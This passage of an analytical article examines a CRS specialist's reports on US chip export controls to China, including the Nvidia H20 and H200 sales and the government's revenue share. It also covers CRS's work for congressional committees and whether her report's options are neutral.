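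In other chip deals, Chinese regulators have told companies to treat Chinese and foreign customers alike, maintain supplies, keep their products compatible with Chinese ones and report every six months. These terms can make it impossible for a company to obey both governments, since the United States may forbid a sale that China requires. They can also help Chinese buyers build up stocks before a new American rule takes effect.

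In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the 2020 terms. Sutter interpreted this as pressure on the company to supply better chips. She also suggested that Beijing might be using its security complaints about the H20 to get access to more advanced products. Later events only partly fit her interpretation. Washington approved a better chip, the H200, but Beijing restricted purchases of that too.

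### The argument over selling chips

In Sutter's summary, supporters of sales say that looser controls would help American companies compete and could keep Chinese customers dependent on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that "conceding an entire market the size of China" makes little strategic sense (BGR, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*). Opponents answer that sales would give China the advanced chips it lacks. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary about the H200, Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House China committee, objected to selling China potentially millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own.

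The two sides also disagree about whether export controls push China to replace American technology. Sutter reported this concern, but pointed out that China already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign companies once domestic ones could compete. China's 2014 chip plan supports her point, since it came four years before Washington began tightening the controls.

Sutter's point refutes the claim that American controls created the Chinese government's policy, but it doesn't settle whether they made the policy work better. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls led Chinese companies and researchers who had been less committed to giving up American technology to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace.

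### The H200 and the government's 25 percent

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China. The January 2026 rules required testing in an American laboratory and limited exports to half the amount sold in the United States, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

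Sutter wrote in the Congressional Research Service's trade briefing of 17 August 2026 that the government was to collect 25 percent of the proceeds. She reported former officials' criticism that the administration was negotiating national security decisions in exchange for trade concessions, which they said broke with past American practice. They were referring to bargains like the 2025 exchange of chip-software licences for magnets.

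The payment also raises a legal question, which Sutter described when the share was 15 percent. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a separate law bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. The government planned to bring the chips, mostly made in Taiwan, through the United States first and collect its share as an import tariff, according to Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. Huang later told House members that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that he had countered with 15, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

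Sutter's August papers don't mention how few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of BIS testified that exports were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

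Beijing was part of the reason. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) described deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

By December the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, but sales were still very small, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Sales can't keep China dependent on American chips, as supporters hope, if Beijing won't let its companies buy them, and so far the licences have not led to the large sales that opponents feared. The low sales support Sutter's view that China's own policy limits what American companies can sell there.

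### What she writes about AI

Sutter treats AI mainly as a use for chips and a field of competition with China. She rarely discusses how AI systems behave or what risks they pose. In their primer of 26 August 2026, Lawrence and Sutter wrote that Trump and Xi might discuss AI safety and risks at a planned summit, and that the two countries' approaches "differ widely", but they didn't explain how.

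They wrote more about how Chinese AI companies compete without buying restricted chips for use in China. The companies use data centres in other countries, build on open-source models and reportedly train their own models on American ones without permission. The AI Diffusion Rule would have addressed the use of foreign data centres. Since mid-November 2026, the US government has again tightened controls on foreign data centres that supply computing power to China, as BigGo Finance reported.

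## Work for congressional committees

CRS does much of its work for Congress in private, so Sutter's published papers on chips and industrial policy may be a small part of what she has written for committees.

### How CRS serves a committee

The U.S. Code requires CRS to advise any committee that asks for help with a bill, or with a proposal from the president or an agency. CRS is supposed to help the committee decide whether the proposal is advisable, estimate its likely results and compare the alternatives. Sutter's title of Specialist comes from the same law, which lists 22 fields for specialists, including international trade. The law makes these specialists available for "special work" with committees and members.

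A request usually starts with a question and a deadline from congressional staff. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, CRS director Karen Donfried said that when the deadline is too short for a fully referenced memorandum, CRS may phone the staff member, ask what the member of Congress most urgently needs to know, and send that instead.

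Once a committee announces a hearing on a bill, any committee or member can ask CRS for a short memorandum on it. The memorandum must explain the bill's purpose and effect, describe similar earlier bills and list what Congress did with each. A committee can also authorise CRS to request documents from a government department on its behalf, and the department must comply. The Library of Congress also lists briefings, seminars and expert testimony among CRS's services.

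The public sees only some of this work. The U.S. Code's *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2021) requires the Librarian of Congress to put CRS's general reports on a public website, but only Congress, or one of its members, offices or committees, may release confidential advice. Donfried promised members in June 2026 that "no one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS".

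In the 2024 fiscal year, CRS gave congressional offices about 75,000 custom responses and wrote 2,500 confidential memoranda, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. CRS also published about 1,000 new reports and updated 1,700. These totals don't show how individual analysts divide their time.

The law on public access also lets the director remove analysts' names from published reports. That may be why the web copies of two 2026 papers that Sutter probably wrote are unsigned. A search for her name will therefore miss some of her work.

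### What is on record for Sutter

Web searches for Sutter's name turn up no congressional testimony by her, no briefings credited to her and no acknowledgment of her in a committee report. A full search of hearing records might find examples. Older records that give only the surname may refer to Robert Sutter.

Committees have cited her papers, however. In late 2023, the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under chairman Michael McCaul, cited them in a published review critical of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

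Two endnotes name Sutter. One cites a 2022 briefing she wrote with Christopher Casey for the finding that nearly 98 percent of the listed items exported to China in 2020 were shipped without a licence. The other cites the same briefing, which it misdates to 2024, on Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business. A third endnote cites the briefing without naming Sutter or Casey, for a passage on how China blurs the line between civilian and military buyers.

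The committee used these facts to support recommendations that CRS could not have made. It wanted BIS to deny all exports to China of items controlled for national security reasons. The 98 percent figure is weak support for that because it covers goods that exporters could ship without applying for a licence. It shows how few exports BIS reviewed, but not how readily BIS approved the ones it did review. The committee also wanted each Entity List entry to cover a company's whole corporate network.

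The review put Chinese government spending on chips at $322 billion, probably taking the figure from the 2023 report by Sutter and two colleagues. The review did not mention that this figure was the total of announced amounts.

The review also mentions a CRS staff briefing at which CRS observed that BIS regards the licence requirement itself as the control. The committee took this to mean that BIS would probably approve the licence. The committee did not name the CRS analyst, who could have been Sutter, Casey or someone else.

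The House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) cited the March 2023 version of the CRS briefing on Made in China 2025 in its strategy for economic competition with China. The citation named no author, but Sutter signed both earlier and later versions of the briefing. The committee cited it to support a short list of Chinese industrial policies, which shows only that committee staff used the briefing as background.

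The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also has speaker pages for Sutter at two events. These were public speaking engagements, not work for a committee.

### The options in her chip report

The "Issues for Congress" part of R48642, Sutter's 2025 report on advanced chips, is the nearest public equivalent to the advice she might give a committee. She set out several options and then listed related bills without matching them to the options. The table pairs the bills and options by subject.

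| Option | Related measures in the report | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Bar revenue-sharing in return for licences, or allow licence fees | None | The government still planned to take 25 percent of H200 proceeds in August 2026 |
| Write BIS rules issued since 2022 into law | H.R. 1122, on exports of some chip technology to China | Introduced in 2025 |
| Make use of BIS's annual licensing report | P.L. 119-34 | Already law |
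| Review what remains open to China and close gaps | H.R. 2683, on remote access to chips | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| | S. 1053 and H.R. 2246, on investment in China | Congress put investment limits in the December 2025 defence act |
| | H.R. 3447 and S. 1705, on chip security; S. 1473, on whistleblowers | Introduced in 2025 |

Sutter's sentence on revenue-sharing is ambiguous. She wrote that Congress could bar profit-sharing in exchange for licences "or permitting BIS to charge fees". She probably meant that Congress could either bar profit-sharing or allow fees, since the law already forbids such fees. In 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended a modest fee on certain licences to pay for enforcement. A modest fee would give the government much less reason to approve a sale than a percentage of the proceeds would.

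BIS can withdraw its own rules, as it did in July 2025 when it dropped the licence requirement for chip-design software weeks after imposing it. If Congress wrote the rules into law, an administration could not trade them away in talks with Beijing without a new law, unless the statute allowed exceptions. But technical limits go out of date quickly, a drawback Sutter doesn't discuss. BIS had to rewrite its October 2022 chip limits after a year because Nvidia had designed chips to avoid them, and Congress might have taken longer.

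P.L. 119-34 requires BIS to send Congress an annual report on its licensing decisions and end-use checks, in which officials confirm where exported goods went. Sutter suggested that Congress assess the report regularly and make sure it also gets export data and BIS's classification decisions. If BIS decides that a product needs no licence, sales of that product do not appear among the licensing decisions. She also suggested that Congress tell BIS to resume its public reports on trade with China, which it had not issued since 2022.

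The House Foreign Affairs Committee's difficulty getting licensing data shows why Congress might want a fixed reporting requirement. McCaul asked for data on listed Chinese companies in November 2020. BIS sent incomplete data six months later, covering only Huawei and SMIC, and sent no more until January 2023. The committee also found that American officials averaged 55 end-use checks a year in China between 2016 and 2021, compared with roughly 4,000 active licences.

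Sutter added that Congress could ask BIS to report on China's progress in chips, including whether Chinese factories can make good chips consistently and in large numbers, which a single advanced chip in a new phone doesn't show.

Sutter's list of what remains open to China includes some chipmaking equipment, computing power rented from third parties, older chip technology, open-source technology, materials, and training for Chinese staff. H.R. 2683 would address the rented computing power by extending export controls to remote access, so a Chinese company could need permission to use a controlled chip in another country. Sutter's one-line summary of the bill is garbled on this point. BIS later tightened its own rules on foreign data centres in November 2026.

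In November 2025, two months after Sutter updated her report, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking equipment. Witnesses blamed insufficient controls by allied countries, weak enforcement and staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025). In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony apparently given at the same hearing, Council on Foreign Relations fellow McGuire called equipment and chip controls one of Washington's most powerful tools in its technology competition with China.

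One measure on Sutter's list, Senate amendment S.Amdt. 3505 to the annual defence bill, doesn't match any of her options. It would have required exporters of advanced chips to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal and that the sale would not create a backlog of American orders. Congress left it out of the final act in December 2025.

Members had introduced all the bills in the table by May 2025, three months before Sutter published the report, so the report can't have inspired them. Any that Congress has not enacted will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Some of their contents may instead become law through the annual defence bill, in which Congress was considering stricter chip controls as of 3 December 2026, according to the Washington Sun's "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls".

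### Whether the report is neutral

Sutter keeps to the rule against recommendations by writing that Congress "could" or "might" act, but several of her options would tighten export controls or make them harder to loosen. She reports the argument for removing controls on advanced chips but offers no option for doing so, such as repealing a rule or raising a performance limit. She also does not estimate what tighter controls would cost American suppliers.

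Her wording also leans towards supporting the controls. She writes that putting BIS's rules into law would "counter PRC and industry pressure to dilute or reverse such rules". "Dilute" implies that the existing rules are worth keeping at full strength, and she treats lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Chinese government as the same kind of problem.

In her defence, Sutter gives both sides of the argument over chip sales, and Congress was already asking these questions. In July 2025 the Republican chairman of the House China committee and five Democratic senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary about chip sales to China. Most of the bills she lists also point towards tighter controls. CRS products are not designed to cover issues "outside the scope of congressional deliberations", according to the agency's *About Site & FAQs*, so a list of options will tend to reflect the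 prevailing views in Congress. Better licensing data would also help both sides, since it could show that a control was failing or unnecessary.

This defence explains most of her choices, but not why the report includes no option to loosen controls. The administration was already approving more sales, and Nvidia wanted to go further. A member of Congress who agreed with them would find their argument in the report, but no suggestion for a bill.

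Critics of CRS more often complain that it is too timid, though the disputes described here did not involve Sutter. In 2004 CRS told staff to be neutral when speaking in public, and some staff objected that they would have to "take no positions and reach no conclusions", according to First Branch Forecast. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report on tax policy after some members of Congress disliked its conclusions, then reissued it with the same conclusions but some softer language. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, recalled that CRS for a time told staff not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". In 2019 the president of the staff union testified that reviewers sometimes told analysts to report only what others had said.

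R48642 shows some of the habits these critics describe. It has no conclusion, and Sutter attributes many of its judgements to "some stakeholders" or "some critics". But she states her main finding, that BIS left gaps in the controls, as her own. Kosar would probably approve, since he called reaching conclusions "the job of an expert". CRS also has a legal duty to help committees decide whether a proposal is advisable, which is hard to do without judging the evidence. By that standard, Sutter was right to say that the controls had gaps, but she should have examined the costs of closing them just as carefully.
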